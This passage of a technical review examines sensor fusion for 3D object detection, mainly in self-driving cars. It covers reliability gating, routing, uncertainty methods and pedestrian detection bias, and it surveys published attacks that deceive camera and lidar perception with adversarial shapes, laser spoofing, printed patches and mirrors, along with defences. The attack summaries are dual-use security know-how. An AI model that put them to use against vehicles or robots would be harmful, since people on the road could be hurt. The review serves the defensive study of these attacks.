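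1. The researchers label whole images as clean, noisy (snow, rain or fog hides everything) or mixed.
2. The software projects lidar-radar features into the image and compares each with the image feature at the same place. The similarity is S = ½ (cosine similarity + 1), which runs from 0 to 1. Training pushes S towards 1 in clean images and towards 0 in noisy ones.
3. The software then computes S for all images, including the mixed ones. This gives approximate reliability labels wherever a lidar or radar feature lands. To tolerate small calibration errors, it takes the best match within a window of 5 × 5 positions.
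4. A small network learns to predict these labels from the image features alone. Its output is the reliability map R.

When the detector is running, only the small network from the last step is needed. It reduces unreliable image features by the gating formula

F_gated = F_camera × (α + (1 − α) · R)

With the default α of 0.2, a feature keeps its full strength where R is 1, 60% of it where R is 0.5, and 20% where R is 0.

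The test results for cars, as average precision in bird's-eye view, show how much the camera's contribution depends on the state of the image:

| Detector | Clean images | Mixed images | Noisy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| L4DR, no camera | 77.0% | 78.4% | 59.0% |
| L4DR with camera, no reliability map | 80.2% | 78.1% | 55.6% |
| L4DR with RAF | 80.4% | 82.1% | 59.0% |
| 3D-LRF, no camera | 68.8% | 73.0% | 38.8% |
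| 3D-LRF with camera, no reliability map | 70.4% | 65.5% | 30.8% |
| 3D-LRF with RAF | 72.2% | 74.5% | 38.4% |

Without a reliability map, adding a camera improved detection on clean images but worsened it on mixed or noisy ones. 3D-LRF lost 7.5 points on mixed images and 8 on noisy ones. With RAF, adding a camera improved detection on mixed images too. On noisy images, RAF only restored the detectors to about their performance without a camera, which is the best one can expect when the image contains nothing useful.

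The results are less consistent when split by type of weather. For 3D boxes, L4DR with RAF beat the version without a camera in five of seven conditions but did slightly worse in rain and sleet. In heavy snow, 3D-LRF scored 14.8% without a camera, 39.5% with an ungated camera and 35.6% with RAF, so the gating removed some useful information. All these results are for ordinary cars. RAF estimates a reliability map only for the camera, not for a degraded lidar or radar.

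Park, Jeong and Yoon also tried gating without the reliability labels, so the network had to learn R only from whether its detections were correct. This lowered L4DR's score from 78.6% with no gating to 76.4%. The score rose to 80.2% with the labels, and to 82.0% with the matching window. A gate can therefore do harm if its training doesn't include any information about which data is bad.

### A choice for each object

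Distance, dirt and shadows affect objects in the same frame differently. MoME, the detector that Park, Kim and colleagues developed, therefore chooses for each object query whether to use camera features, lidar features or both. Zhao and colleagues extend this approach in SARFusion by adding an estimate of the overall conditions. SARFusion works in four steps:

1. **Scene estimate.** A small network takes in all the camera and lidar features and summarises the conditions in a list of numbers, c. During training, the researchers match c to short text descriptions of the scene, such as its weather and time of day. The detector needs no text when it is running.
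2. **Local evidence.** For each object query, the software projects the query's position into the image and onto the lidar grid. It collects features only from a small window around each projected position and combines them by attention into a second list, e.
3. **Choice of branch.** A router converts e and c into three probabilities that sum to 1, one each for the camera branch, the lidar branch and the fused branch. If they are 0.15, 0.25 and 0.60, the query goes to the fused branch.
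4. **Detection.** The chosen branch alone produces the object's class, box and confidence score.

Zhao and colleagues train the three branches first, then the scene estimate, and finally the router. They degrade or remove one sensor's data and teach the router to choose the branch that uses the other. Training everything at once gave 65.7% mAP on clean data instead of 71.1%, probably because the router had to choose between branches that did not yet work.

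These are the mAP figures that Zhao and colleagues report for simulated conditions on nuScenes:

| Condition | BEVFusion | CMT | SARFusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 68.5% | 70.3% | 71.1% |
| Fog | 54.1% | 61.4% | 69.2% |
| Rain | 66.1% | 62.6% | 69.7% |
| Snow | 62.8% | 63.5% | 64.8% |
| Strong sunlight | 64.4% | 66.3% | 68.3% |

SARFusion's lead in fog is large, at 15 points over BEVFusion and almost 8 over CMT, but the comparison with CMT is doubtful. Park, Kim and colleagues report 66.3% for CMT in fog and 62.6% in snow. Zhao and colleagues give the same two numbers for CMT in sunlight and rain, so one of the two papers may have put figures under the wrong conditions. Zhao and colleagues also leave out MoME, which scored 67.9% in fog, only 1.3 points below SARFusion.

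Zhao and colleagues also measured each part's contribution on clean data. A single fused branch scored 70.7% mAP. Using all three branches without the router lowered the score to 52.4%. Adding the router raised it to 70.8%, and adding the scene estimate raised it further to 71.1%.

Extra branches can do so much harm because their confidence scores are not comparable. Suppose detections that the camera branch scores at 0.8 are correct half the time, while those that the lidar branch scores at 0.6 are correct four times in five. Software that keeps the detection with the highest score will choose the one less likely to be correct. When Park, Kim and colleagues tested this rule on their three branches, mAP fell from 70.3% to 33.4%.

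On clean data, the router mostly recovers accuracy lost by adding the extra branches. Zhao and colleagues do not report the same test in fog, so it is unclear how much of SARFusion's advantage in fog is due to routing. The scene estimate also needed direct supervision. Without the text descriptions, mAP fell to 69.6%, which is lower than with no scene estimate. This matches the result for unsupervised gating in RAF.

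### Recognising bad data

All these remedies assume that the network can detect a degraded sensor from the data. The evidence for this is strongest for the failures that developers used in training. When Park, Kim and colleagues removed the lidar data, MoME's router sent 92% of queries to the camera branch, and when they removed the images, it sent all of them to the lidar branch. In simulated fog, it sent 99% to the fused branch, compared with 94% on clean data. MoME still performed well in fog, but its router was not detecting the fog and switching sensors.

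A failure not covered in training can be much worse. Thai and colleagues tested MoME with simulated crosstalk, in which pulses from other lidars create false measurements, and MoME's mAP fell from 71.2% to 10.8%. Adding small networks that try to correct the damaged features raised it only to 16.3%.

It is unclear how general this collapse is. The same comparison lists 67.3% for BEVFusion, which has no router, but that figure averages five severity levels, while MoME's covers one. In *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection*, BEVFusion scored 58.4% under heavy crosstalk. Thai and colleagues do not explain why MoME collapsed despite its good record on missing sensors, and the cause may be specific to their setup.

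Deliberate deception is harder still, because a deceived sensor may produce data that looks normal. In RAF's labels, an image counts as unreliable when snow, rain or fog hides the scene, so a sharp, well-lit image of something misleading would probably be rated highly reliable.

Disagreement between sensors is another possible warning sign. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) suggests that a system could give the camera less weight when camera and radar disagree, but does not test this. Disagreement alone does not show which sensor is wrong, and healthy sensors often disagree. A simple disagreement alarm would have gone off for more than a third of the pedestrians in Cao and colleagues' tests.

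### What confidence scores can guarantee

If a network's scores were accurate estimates of its own error rate, a machine could use them to decide when to rely on a detection. Three statistical methods are designed for roughly this purpose, but each depends on an assumption that may not hold in bad weather or against an opponent.

**Confidence calibration** adjusts the scores so that they match how often detections are correct:

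P(correct | score = s) = s

A common method is temperature scaling. The network computes a raw number z and converts it into a score with 1 / (1 + exp(−z / T)). Engineers choose T using labelled data kept out of training. If detections scored at 0.9 are right only 75% of the time, a T of 2 lowers those scores to 0.75.

The adjusted scores are right on average for data like that used to choose T, but they can still be wrong for a particular condition. Suppose a detector gives 1,000 detections a score of 0.9. In clear weather, 874 of 950 are correct, and in fog, 26 of 50 are. Overall, exactly 90% are correct, so the confidence calibration looks perfect, but in fog only about half are correct. Confidence calibration also does not correct for misses, because a person the detector does not report has no score.

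**Detection of unfamiliar inputs**, also called out-of-distribution detection, measures how much a new input differs from the training data. A detector can calculate the distance between the input's features and the nearest training features, and raise an alarm if that distance exceeds a threshold. Engineers can set the threshold so that, for example, 1% of ordinary frames cause an alarm. The false alarm rate should stay near 1% if future ordinary frames resemble those used to set the threshold. At 20 frames a second, that is still one false alarm every five seconds on average.

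The method has no matching guarantee of catching unfamiliar inputs, since nobody can sample everything that might appear. Unfamiliar inputs are also not the same as errors, because a detector may correctly find a person in an unusual coat but miss people in a kind of fog that was common in its training data.

**Conformal prediction** replaces a single answer with a set or region that contains the truth with a chosen probability. Suppose engineers want a circle that contains a detected person's true position at least 90% of the time. They take n detections with known true positions, measure the position errors, and sort them from smallest to largest. The radius q is the error at rank

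k = (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up

With 99 examples, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 0.8 m, the software draws a circle with a radius of 0.8 m around each new detection. For classes, the method produces a list, such as "pedestrian or cyclist", which gets longer when the detector is less certain.

The guarantee is mathematically exact however poor the network is, although a poor network will produce large circles or long lists. It requires the old and new examples to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would not change their joint probability. A new case from smoke is not exchangeable with examples from clear days, and neither is a case that an opponent has chosen because the detector handles it badly. Even when the examples are exchangeable, the 90% is an average, so coverage could be 92% in clear weather and 52% in rare fog, as in the example above. The circle also exists only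 for people the detector has found.

*Cocoon* (2024) uses conformal prediction to estimate uncertainty for each object and its features, then uses those estimates to set the fusion weights. The estimates may be a better basis for the weights than raw scores, but a guarantee about them does not automatically apply to the final detections.

### When neither sensor is usable

SARFusion's router has no option to reject both sensors. Its three probabilities always sum to 1, so it still picks a branch in smoke that blocks both sensors, even if the probabilities are 0.34, 0.33 and 0.33. The weights used by Huang and colleagues also sum to 1. These probabilities and weights only rate the sensors relative to each other, so they don't show whether either sensor is good enough.

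Cao and colleagues subtract the share of objects that the lidar detector found from the share that the camera detector found. The difference is −3 percentage points for all objects within 10 m and −4 for bicycles at all distances, so the two cases look nearly identical by this measure. They therefore also calculate joint coverage, the share of objects that at least one detector found, which is 95% for the objects within 10 m but only 54% for the bicycles. A machine could use a map of joint coverage to identify where an absence of detections is weak evidence that nothing is there.

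No improvement in weighting can solve this, because of a basic result in information theory called the data processing inequality:

I(person; output) ≤ I(person; camera data and lidar data)

I measures how much information one quantity gives about another. However the software processes the data, its output cannot contain more information about whether a person is present than the data did. If smoke makes the data look the same with and without a person, the right-hand side is zero. A network can still make a prediction from patterns in its training data, for instance that people often stand at crossings, but that prediction is not evidence of whether someone is at this crossing now. Thai and colleagues found a similar limit in practice. Their correction networks raised MoME's mAP by 2.3 points when the lidar covered only part of its usual field of view, but lowered it from 42.4% to 42.1%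 when all lidar data was missing.

The alternative is for the system to abstain by reporting that it cannot tell. This output must be distinct from an empty list of detections. If software treats "cannot tell" as "nobody there", a car may drive or a weapon may fire into a place where people are hidden.

Abstention lowers the error rate only if the system's confidence is lowest where it is most often wrong. Suppose it judges 100 places and gets 12 wrong. If it abstains on the 20 with the lowest confidence scores, and 9 of the errors are among them, it gets 3 of the remaining 80 wrong, or about 4%. If only 2 of the errors are among them, it gets 10 of the 80 wrong, or 12.5%, which is no better than the original 12%. Deception tends to produce the second result, because it causes errors that the system scores with high confidence.

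A machine that often abstains is also less useful, and an opponent with a smoke generator can make it abstain at will. To reach an answer, the machine needs new information. It can wait for the air to clear, move somewhere else, or use a sensor that works in those conditions.

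## Deliberate deception of the sensors

Engineers often treat sensor fusion as a defence against deception because an attacker would seem to need to fool the camera and the lidar at the same time. If one trick worked on the camera one time in ten, another worked on the lidar one time in ten, and the two were independent, both would work together only one time in a hundred. The argument has three premises:

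1. No single action deceives both sensors.
2. False data from one sensor contradicts the data from the other.
3. When the sensors disagree, the software follows the one that is right.

Cao, Wang and colleagues (2021) argue in *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* that as long as one sensor has not been attacked, some possible fusion algorithm can rely on it to detect or prevent the attack. This doesn't guarantee that the algorithm in a particular machine does so.

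Researchers have found exceptions to all three premises, mostly using driving data and simulation. How much the attacker has to know matters as much as the success rate. In a white-box test, the researchers can calculate what will mislead the detector because they have full access to its network, which they lack in a black-box test.

### One object that both sensors miss

A sticker changes an object's colours but barely affects the lidar point cloud, and previous studies had used lasers only against lidar. Changing an object's shape affects both the point cloud and the camera image, so Cao, Wang and colleagues calculated slightly altered shapes for a traffic cone, a bench and a child's toy car. They had full access to the detectors they wanted to fool.

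They inserted digital versions of these objects into 100 KITTI scenes, 7 m in front of the car. They tested four pairs of detectors, each with one lidar and one camera detector, drawn from the open-source self-driving systems Baidu Apollo and Autoware.AI. Each pair found the unaltered objects in every scene. Both detectors in each pair missed the altered cone and bench in every scene, and the altered toy car in 91% to 97% of scenes. When neither detector reports anything, no rule for combining their outputs can recover the object.

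Random dents of about the same size fooled both detectors in only 8% of scenes. A tester who collected battered cones from building sites would conclude that the system handles damage well, and would probably never find the shape that fools it every time.

The physical tests were more limited:

- On a real road, a car with a 64-beam lidar drove around a 75 cm cube. The lidar detector found an ordinary box of that size in 84 of 99 scans and the altered, 3D-printed cube in 1 of 108. This test did not use a camera.
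- On a miniature road with a real camera and lidar, a pair of detectors found an ordinary model cone at 19 of 20 positions. At the same 20 positions, both detectors missed the altered cone 18 times.
- In a simulator, a car controlled by Apollo at 30 km/h stopped for the ordinary cone in all 100 runs and hit the altered one in all 100.

Cao, Wang and colleagues did not test a full-size object with both sensors on a moving car. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) correctly describes their objects as able to evade all the fusion-based detectors tested, but all of those systems ran separate detectors and joined their outputs with fixed rules. The researchers did not test networks that merge features, such as BEVFusion. The results are also weak evidence about hiding people, whose shape changes as they move.

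Keeping a detector's network secret gives only limited protection. Toy cars designed to fool one pair of detectors also fooled the others about 75% of the time. *Agent-OBJ* (2026) describes a black-box method that uses only the confidence scores from camera and fused detectors, and reports that the resulting objects also fool other detectors and work from different viewpoints. An opponent using this method still needs a detector to practise on, but it doesn't have to be the one in the machine.

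An attacker could also use separate signals to deceive both sensors at once. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026), in *SoK: The Next Frontier in AV Security*, simulated false lidar returns combined with infrared interference in the camera, and reported that the combination produced high-confidence phantom objects. Their test was entirely digital, so it is not evidence that anyone could coordinate the two signals on a real road.

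### False points that match the image

Spoofing means sending a sensor false signals so that it detects objects that aren't there or misses objects that are. To spoof lidar, an attacker fires laser pulses that the sensor registers as reflections of its own pulses. *Security Analysis of Camera-LiDAR Fusion Against Black-Box Attacks on Autonomous Vehicles* (Hallyburton, Liu and colleagues, 2021) studies an attacker who knows nothing about the car's software and cannot affect its camera.

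They added as many as 200 false points to KITTI scans, a small part of a full scan but a lot for one object, since a person 30 m from a nuScenes car returns only four to nine points. Fusion gave good protection when they placed the false points without regard to the camera image, with some fused detectors reporting the phantom object less than 1% of the time.

It gave much less protection when the false points lay in the same direction as a real object. A pixel does not show how far away an object is, so the image of a real car at 50 m appears to confirm false points at 25 m. The second premise fails here because correct camera data does not contradict the false lidar data.

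To do this, the attacker needs to know only roughly where the real object is. Hallyburton and colleagues tested three lidar-only and five fused detectors in more than 75 million simulated cases, and all eight were vulnerable. Some attacks created a phantom object, some hid a real one, and others made the detector report a real car at the wrong distance. The machine may then brake for no reason because the car appears too close, or brake too late because it appears too far away.

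The researchers also used real laser equipment to check that such points were feasible, and showed in a simulator that the false object could persist long enough to mislead Apollo's tracking and driving. However, the large comparison of detectors used simulated points, and real spoofing has tighter limits. Zhang and colleagues report that phantoms are still difficult to create within 5 m of a car with a modern lidar and a robust detector. Fog, heavy rain and snow also weaken the attacker's laser.

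### Changing only the camera image

The third premise is easiest to test by deceiving one sensor and leaving the other's data untouched. In *Fusion Is Not Enough*, Cheng, Choi and colleagues (2023) deceived the camera, although lidar contributes more to most fused detectors. Their adversarial patches were printed patterns calculated with full access to each network. They tested six fused detectors on 375 nuScenes frames, first with the patch on a target object and then with it on the road.

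| Detector | Target's confidence score, normal | Target's score with a pattern on it | mAP, normal | mAP with a pattern on the road |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransFusion | 0.66 | 0.07 | 75.8% | 75.9% |
| DeepInteraction | 0.66 | 0.11 | 80.7% | 80.8% |
| UVTR | 0.89 | 0.19 | 85.0% | 86.2% |
| PointAugmenting | 0.73 | 0.18 | 72.4% | 71.6% |
| BEVFusion (MIT) | 0.71 | 0.22 | 88.6% | 55.3% |
| BEVFusion (PKU) | 0.71 | 0.17 | 82.4% | 35.3% |

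BEVFusion (MIT) is the design described earlier, and BEVFusion (PKU) is a separate design with the same name.

A pattern on the target lowered its mean score from 0.728 to 0.156, while the mAP for other objects stayed at about 95%. At a threshold of 0.3, all six detectors would miss the target, even though the lidar points on it were normal. TransFusion's score fell by the largest proportion, 89%, to almost zero. It takes its starting points for locating objects from the lidar, but its final score also depends on the image, which the pattern had altered.

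Patterns on the road harmed only the two BEVFusion designs. Average precision for pedestrians fell from 98.9% to 33.7% in the MIT version and from 99.0% to 24.2% in the PKU version. A plausible reason is that BEVFusion spreads image features from the whole scene over its grid and then mixes neighbouring cells, whereas detectors such as TransFusion mainly use the pixels around each candidate object. The same property lets BEVFusion detect a person who has no lidar points, so it may be hard to remove the weakness without losing that ability.

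Cheng and colleagues calculated each road pattern for one scene with the car stationary, so their results do not show that such a pattern would work against passing traffic. Their physical test was also limited, because it paired new photographs with existing lidar scans. They photographed three people crossing a closed road and used these photographs to replace the front-camera images in 30 nuScenes frames, but kept the original lidar scans, which contained other people in similar positions. In this test, a printed pattern lowered the people's mean score from 0.672 to 0.217.

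Camera-radar fusion has a similar weakness. According to *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving*, a large change in the camera features can dominate the merged features. Moderate distortion of the image did almost as much harm as the strongest distortion tested.

### Erased lidar returns at road speed

Spoofing can also hide real objects from a lidar by overwriting their reflections with stronger pulses. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues (2025) built equipment that could aim at a car from 110 m away. Earlier tests on moving vehicles had reached at most 5 km/h, with the attacker no more than 15 m away.

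Sato and colleagues tested two roadside attacks on a car's roof-mounted lidar as a person drove the car towards a pedestrian on a private road at up to 60 km/h. The first attack needs no knowledge of the lidar's scan timing. The second is designed for lidars that authenticate their own pulses, and needs some knowledge of the timing. The first attack hid the pedestrian from the detector in all scans between 70 and 30 m away and in 96% of those between 30 and 20 m. At 60 km/h, a car travels from 70 m to 20 m away in three seconds. The researchers give the braking distance as 20 m, but this excludes reaction time, and each half-second of reaction adds about 8 m.

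The second method was less reliable. At 60 km/h it succeeded in every scan beyond 40 m, in 87% between 40 and 30 m, and in 50% between 30 and 20 m. Even without interference, the detector used with this lidar found the pedestrian in only 49% of scans between 30 and 20 m, so the attack may have had little effect at that distance.

Sato and colleagues also attacked a vehicle that Autoware was driving. The vehicle normally stopped 7 m short of an inflatable car, but under attack it drove into it at 5 km/h. In another run, at 15 km/h, the vehicle stopped for a wall that did not exist. To create the false wall, the attackers had to know the lidar's exact scan pattern and its exact position in that pattern at each moment.

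The experiments are strong evidence that someone can deceive a lidar at road speed, but they do not test fusion as a defence, because none of these detectors used a camera. Sato and colleagues consider fusion far from sufficient, mainly because other researchers have deceived cameras and radars too, and because current self-driving cars rely heavily on lidar.

Yu and colleagues' test with missing lidar points makes this pessimism plausible, because TransFusion detected very few of the affected objects even though the images were intact. But a spoofed scan may contain scattered false points where the object was, and a fused detector might do better or worse with those than with missing points.

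### Mirrors and electromagnetic interference

An attacker can create false lidar returns with a mirror instead of a laser. A lidar calculates the position of each point as if the pulse had travelled in a straight line, so if a mirror deflects a pulse onto another surface, that surface appears to be behind the mirror. Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, tested ordinary mirrors against a car running Autoware. The attacker needed only general knowledge of the road and of how lidars work.

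A lidar-only detector classified a phantom object as a vehicle with 65% to 74% confidence, and the car, driving itself at 8 km/h, stopped for it. In a separate test with a person driving, a mirror hid a real traffic cone from the lidar. The car's map marked the area as free space because the deflected pulses returned from the ground and looked like a clear road. A monitor that checks for missing data would probably not detect this, since the lidar still received returns.

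The researchers tested only in clear, dry weather and at low speed. They did not let the car drive itself towards a hidden object. In a simulation, the car braked for a phantom object and was hit from behind, but the following car used only a simple rule for keeping its distance.

Zhang and colleagues describe work by Jin and colleagues in which electromagnetic interference with a lidar's electronics altered the point cloud and could switch the lidar off. A lidar that has switched off is easy to detect, but altered points may look like ordinary data. According to Zhang and colleagues, an attacker must be close and precisely aligned to interfere with motion sensors in a similar way. It is unclear how far this also limits attacks on lidar.

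### From a deceived sensor to a crash

Each of these studies leaves out part of the chain from deception to harm:

| Study | What the attacker knows | Did the detection system use both sensors? | Did the software drive a real car? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cao, Wang and colleagues | the full networks | yes, separate detectors joined by rules | no, simulation only |
| Hallyburton and colleagues | roughly where a real object is | yes, in five of eight | no, simulation only |
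| Cheng and colleagues | the full networks | yes, merged features | no |
| Sato and colleagues | to erase returns, at most the lidar's scan timing; to add a wall, its exact scan pattern and current position | no, lidar only | yes, at 5 and 15 km/h |
| Yahia and colleagues | the road layout and how lidars work | no, lidar only | yes, at 8 km/h |

None of them deceived a fused detector on a real car that was driving itself. In the wider literature, Zhang and colleagues reviewed 59 attacks on detection or localisation and found that researchers had tested only four against sensor fusion. Khan, Islam and Hasan found that 41 of 48 studies manipulated the sensor input and only six targeted fusion itself. They also found that most tests used simulation or recorded data, which they attribute partly to cost and safety rules.

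According to Zhang and colleagues, movement makes it hard to sustain an error long enough to affect a decision. A pattern calculated in advance looks different as the distance and angle change, and the attacker seldom knows the exact sensors or software. They cite a study of attacks on software that predicts where other vehicles will go, which found that sustaining the error over six frames was much harder than causing it in one.

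Tracking filters out brief errors, but it can also help an attacker. Suppose a tracker needs three detections in a row to open a track and receives ten frames a second for three seconds. If a phantom object appears in 10% of frames at random, the tracker has about a 2.5% chance of opening a track for it. If the phantom appears in half the frames, the chance rises to 91%. Once a track exists, the tracker fills in short gaps, which makes an intermittent phantom look steady.

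The same rule makes it harder to recover a hidden person. If an attack hides someone in 96% of frames, the detector will probably find them at least once in those three seconds. But the chance of three detections in a row is only about 0.2%, so the tracker would almost certainly miss the person. Requiring fewer detections would help, but the tracker would also accept more phantoms. These figures only illustrate the trade-off, because real errors are not independent from frame to frame.

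Whether an error matters also depends on the situation. The pedestrian in Sato and colleagues' high-speed test stood 2 m outside the lane, so failing to detect them would not in itself have caused a collision. A phantom in the next lane may have no effect until the software predicts that it will move into the car's path. A high success rate against a detector is therefore not a probability of harm, but it is still a serious warning because an attacker can choose when and where the error would matter.

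### Defences and their limits

Most defences work against a particular kind of attack:

| Attack | Defence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| False points from a laser | random pulse timing | stops attacks that need a predictable scan |
| Erased lidar returns | pulse authentication | limits an attacker without timing knowledge to removing about 20% of points, but one with it removed 96% to 100% |
| False points from a laser | physical consistency checks | greatly reduce careless spoofing near the car, but points that match the image pass |
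| Altered objects | smoothing the input data | cuts the success rate from 100% to 66% |
| Altered objects | retraining the camera detector on altered objects | cuts the success rate from 100% to 69% |
| Mirrors | thermal camera | revealed the mirror and the lack of a real object, but without a measured error rate |

**Pulse authentication** lets a lidar check that a returning pulse has the pattern it sent. The 20% figure comes from indoor tests with two lidar models. A third model's authentication was so simple that the older attack could remove all the points in the targeted area. According to Sato and colleagues, manufacturers added both authentication and random timing to stop lidars interfering with each other, not for security. Stronger authentication would need more pulses, which could endanger people's eyes or shorten the lidar's range. Authentication should be useless against mirrors,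 because the pulses they redirect are the lidar's own.

Physical consistency checks rely on solid objects blocking light. If a detector reports a car but the lidar receives many returns from behind it, the detection is probably false. Another check looks for the empty "shadow" that a real object should leave in the point cloud. Hallyburton and colleagues rebuilt several of these defences and confirmed that two worked well against careless spoofing, but the shadow check performed worse than its developers had reported. False lidar points that matched the camera image got past the existing defences. These checks also start from a reported object, so they cannot help when an attack prevents an object from being detected.

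Comparing camera and lidar detections should expose phantom objects that only the lidar detects. Yahia and colleagues propose a monitor for such conflicts but have not built it. They warn that cameras often miss real objects in the dark, so a simple rule that discards any lidar detection the camera doesn't confirm could remove a correct one. A thermal camera can provide a third check, but it works poorly when objects and their surroundings are at similar temperatures.

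Smoothing and retraining left the altered objects effective in about two-thirds of cases. The real protection may be weaker, because Cao, Wang and colleagues note that attackers who know about a smoothing defence can design around it. They also tried a more direct form of adversarial training, in which the network trains on new attacks calculated against it. They used a simplified version to save time, and it reduced the attacks' success rate only to 95%.

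**Certified robustness** provides a mathematical proof instead of a test result. For an input x and a network f, the proof covers every change δ up to a chosen size ε:

f(x + δ) = f(x) whenever ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

The size ‖δ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all input values. No attacker can defeat the guarantee while ‖δ‖ stays within the limit ε, but ε is usually very small. Cao, Wang and colleagues cite an ε of 0.5 for ordinary photographs. If colour values run from 0 to 1, changing a single value by half its range reaches this limit.

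A 224 × 224 pixel photograph has 150,528 colour values. A pattern that covers 1% of the photograph and changes each value there by 0.3 has a size of 0.3 × √1,505, or about 11.6, which is 23 times the limit. Zhang and colleagues list research that extends certification to multi-sensor detectors, but each guarantee covers only the kind and size of change its proof assumes. A proof about pixel values, for example, does not cover a bent traffic cone or a mirror.

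Khan, Islam and Hasan found that about three-quarters of the 48 studies they reviewed offered either no defence or one designed for a specific attack. Sixteen of the studies proposed defences that use several sensors, often without testing whether fusion could stop the attack in question.

A machine that cannot prevent an attack may still be able to recognise it and slow down, as Sato and colleagues recommend. They expect attacks that erase lidar returns to be fairly easy to recognise because they leave a distinctive pattern of random points, but they did not test an alarm. An altered traffic cone leaves no such pattern, and both detectors miss it.

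## Recognising people

People are harder to detect than vehicles even when nobody interferes with the sensors. A person is much smaller than a car, bends at many joints while a car is rigid, wears clothes of any shape or colour, and is often partly hidden. Nearly all the measurements below come from roads, where most people are upright.

### How many laser points land on a person

The number of points depends on how large the person appears from the lidar and how closely it spaces its pulses. For a person of height h and width w at distance R,

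points ≈ (57.3 × h / R) / vertical spacing × (57.3 × w / R) / horizontal spacing

where 57.3 converts the angles to degrees. Take a spacing of 1.33° vertically and 0.2° horizontally, which is what the nuScenes lidar would give if it spun at half the speed. A standing person 1.75 m tall and half a metre wide gets about 27 points at 20 m and about 4 at 50 m. Doubling the distance cuts the number to a quarter.

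Posture and cover reduce it further. The table models the person as a flat rectangle, 30 cm high when lying down, that returns every pulse.

| Person | Average points at 20 m | Average points at 50 m | Chance that no beam hits them at 20 m | Chance that no beam hits them at 50 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standing in the open | 27 | 4 | 0% | 0% |
| Standing behind a wall, top 50 cm exposed | 8 | 1 | 0% | 57% |
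| Lying across the line of sight | 16 | 3 | 35% | 74% |
| Lying with feet towards the lidar | 5 | 1 | 35% | 74% |

The averages for people lying down are misleading because the beams are 46 cm apart vertically at 20 m, so someone lying across the line of sight gets either a row of about 25 points or none. A lidar on a roof does slightly better because its beams also hit the top of the body. If both the machine and the person are still, combining successive scans does not fill the gaps between beams, because the beams pass at the same heights each time.

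*MR-LiDAR* (Cui, Cao and colleagues, 2026) compared four roadside lidars on cars, bicycles and e-bikes. An object with fewer than 40 points generally appeared as a sparse cluster, and one scan was not enough to determine its size, position and orientation reliably. By the formula above, a standing person falls below 40 points at about 16 m. The number of beams on the datasheet is a poor guide to performance because only beams that hit the object help. An 80-beam lidar that concentrates its beams near the horizon put about three times as many on the objects as it would have with evenly spaced beams.

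A farm robot's 16-beam lidar also recorded few points per person. *Robots for Kiwifruit Harvesting and Pollination* (2025) reports a median of 51 points per pedestrian in its test data and describes the resolution as very low even within 10 m. The lidar's beams are 2° apart, or 1.75 m at 50 m, so at that distance at most one beam can cross a person 1.7 m tall.

A car presents about three times the area of a standing person from behind, and nearly eight times from the side. Caesar and colleagues say cars are also more reflective, and they found more lidar points on cars than on pedestrians at various distances.

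### Scores by distance

Detectors can work with fewer points than they once needed. In *MODISSA* (2021), a pedestrian detector for a 64-beam lidar performed reasonably well only up to 22 m, where a standing person returns about 80 points. It also did worse when the lidar was at a different angle than in the training data.

The longest-range results come from Narasimhan, Vhavle and colleagues (2026), in *AevaScenes*, who recorded streets and highways around San Francisco and annotated objects up to 400 m away. Their lidars measure how fast each point is moving towards or away from the sensor, as well as its distance. These are the average precisions of VoxelNeXt, one of four lidar-only detectors they tested:

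| Input | Vehicles, 0–100 m | 100–200 m | 200–400 m | Pedestrians, 0–100 m | 100–200 m | 200–400 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One scan | 84% | 71% | 39% | 77% | 46% | 0% |
| One scan with speed | 86% | 76% | 60% | 79% | 58% | 6% |
| Five scans | 83% | 70% | 48% | 80% | 54% | 23% |
| Five scans with speed | 86% | 74% | 53% | 81% | 61% | 29% |

Within 100 m, the detector did almost as well on pedestrians as on vehicles, but the gap widened with distance. Speed data helped most with moving people, raising TransFusion's single-scan score from 0% to 42% for pedestrians moving at more than 1 m/s at 200 to 400 m. But this cue is missing when a person stands still, lies down or walks straight across the line of sight.

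These results are probably better than most machines would achieve. Most of the researchers work for the company that makes the lidars, and the test counts only objects with at least five lidar points. A standing person 50 m from the 32-beam lidar above would often return fewer than five.

Other recent results for people are much worse. *Class-Adaptive Cooperative Perception for Multi-Class LiDAR-based 3D Object Detection in V2X Systems* (2026) tests systems that share lidar data between vehicles and roadside units. One detector's score for vehicles fell from 81.0% at close range to 36.5% at long range. Pedestrian scores were low at every distance, between about 10% and 16% for all the methods. *Walking Further* (2026) reports that most existing 3D detectors perform poorly on sparse lidar data of people, particularly beyond 30 m.

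A camera can compensate for some of this sparseness. *MambaFusion* reports that on nuScenes, adding cameras to BEVFusion's lidar detector raised mAP, averaged over all classes, by 1.4 points within 20 m, 4.2 points between 20 and 30 m, and 7.3 points beyond that. On KITTI, though, *All You Need for Object Detection* (2025) found that fusion clearly helped with vehicles but only marginally with pedestrians. The camera may have less to add on KITTI because its lidar has 64 beams, compared with 32 for nuScenes. In one highway scene in *FOMO-3D* (2026), a lidar detector missed a person, an image detector found them, and the fused detector kept the detection.

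### Which people camera detectors miss

Averages for pedestrians also hide differences between groups of people. Li, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Bias Behind the Wheel*, ran eight camera detectors on street images from Europe and the United States, using only people at least 50 pixels tall and little hidden. These are average miss rates:

| Group | All images | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 23.8% | 18.8% | 37.7% |
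| Children | 43.9% | 41.3% | 63.2% |
| Men | 20.3% | 17.2% | 33.2% |
| Women | 21.5% | 17.3% | 36.6% |
| Lighter skin | 30.2% | 27.3% | 47.2% |
| Darker skin | 29.7% | 27.2% | 44.0% |

The clearest difference is by age. All eight detectors missed children more often than adults, and a better detector did not remove the problem. Cascade R-CNN missed 5% of adults but 27% of children. The night figure for children is less certain because it comes from only about 70 children.

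Children's smaller size probably explains part of the gap, since the people detectors missed tended to look small in the images. Brandao (2019) found the same pattern in older detectors in *Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms*. He suggests that children are also rare in training data and move in more varied ways, such as running, playing and bending down.

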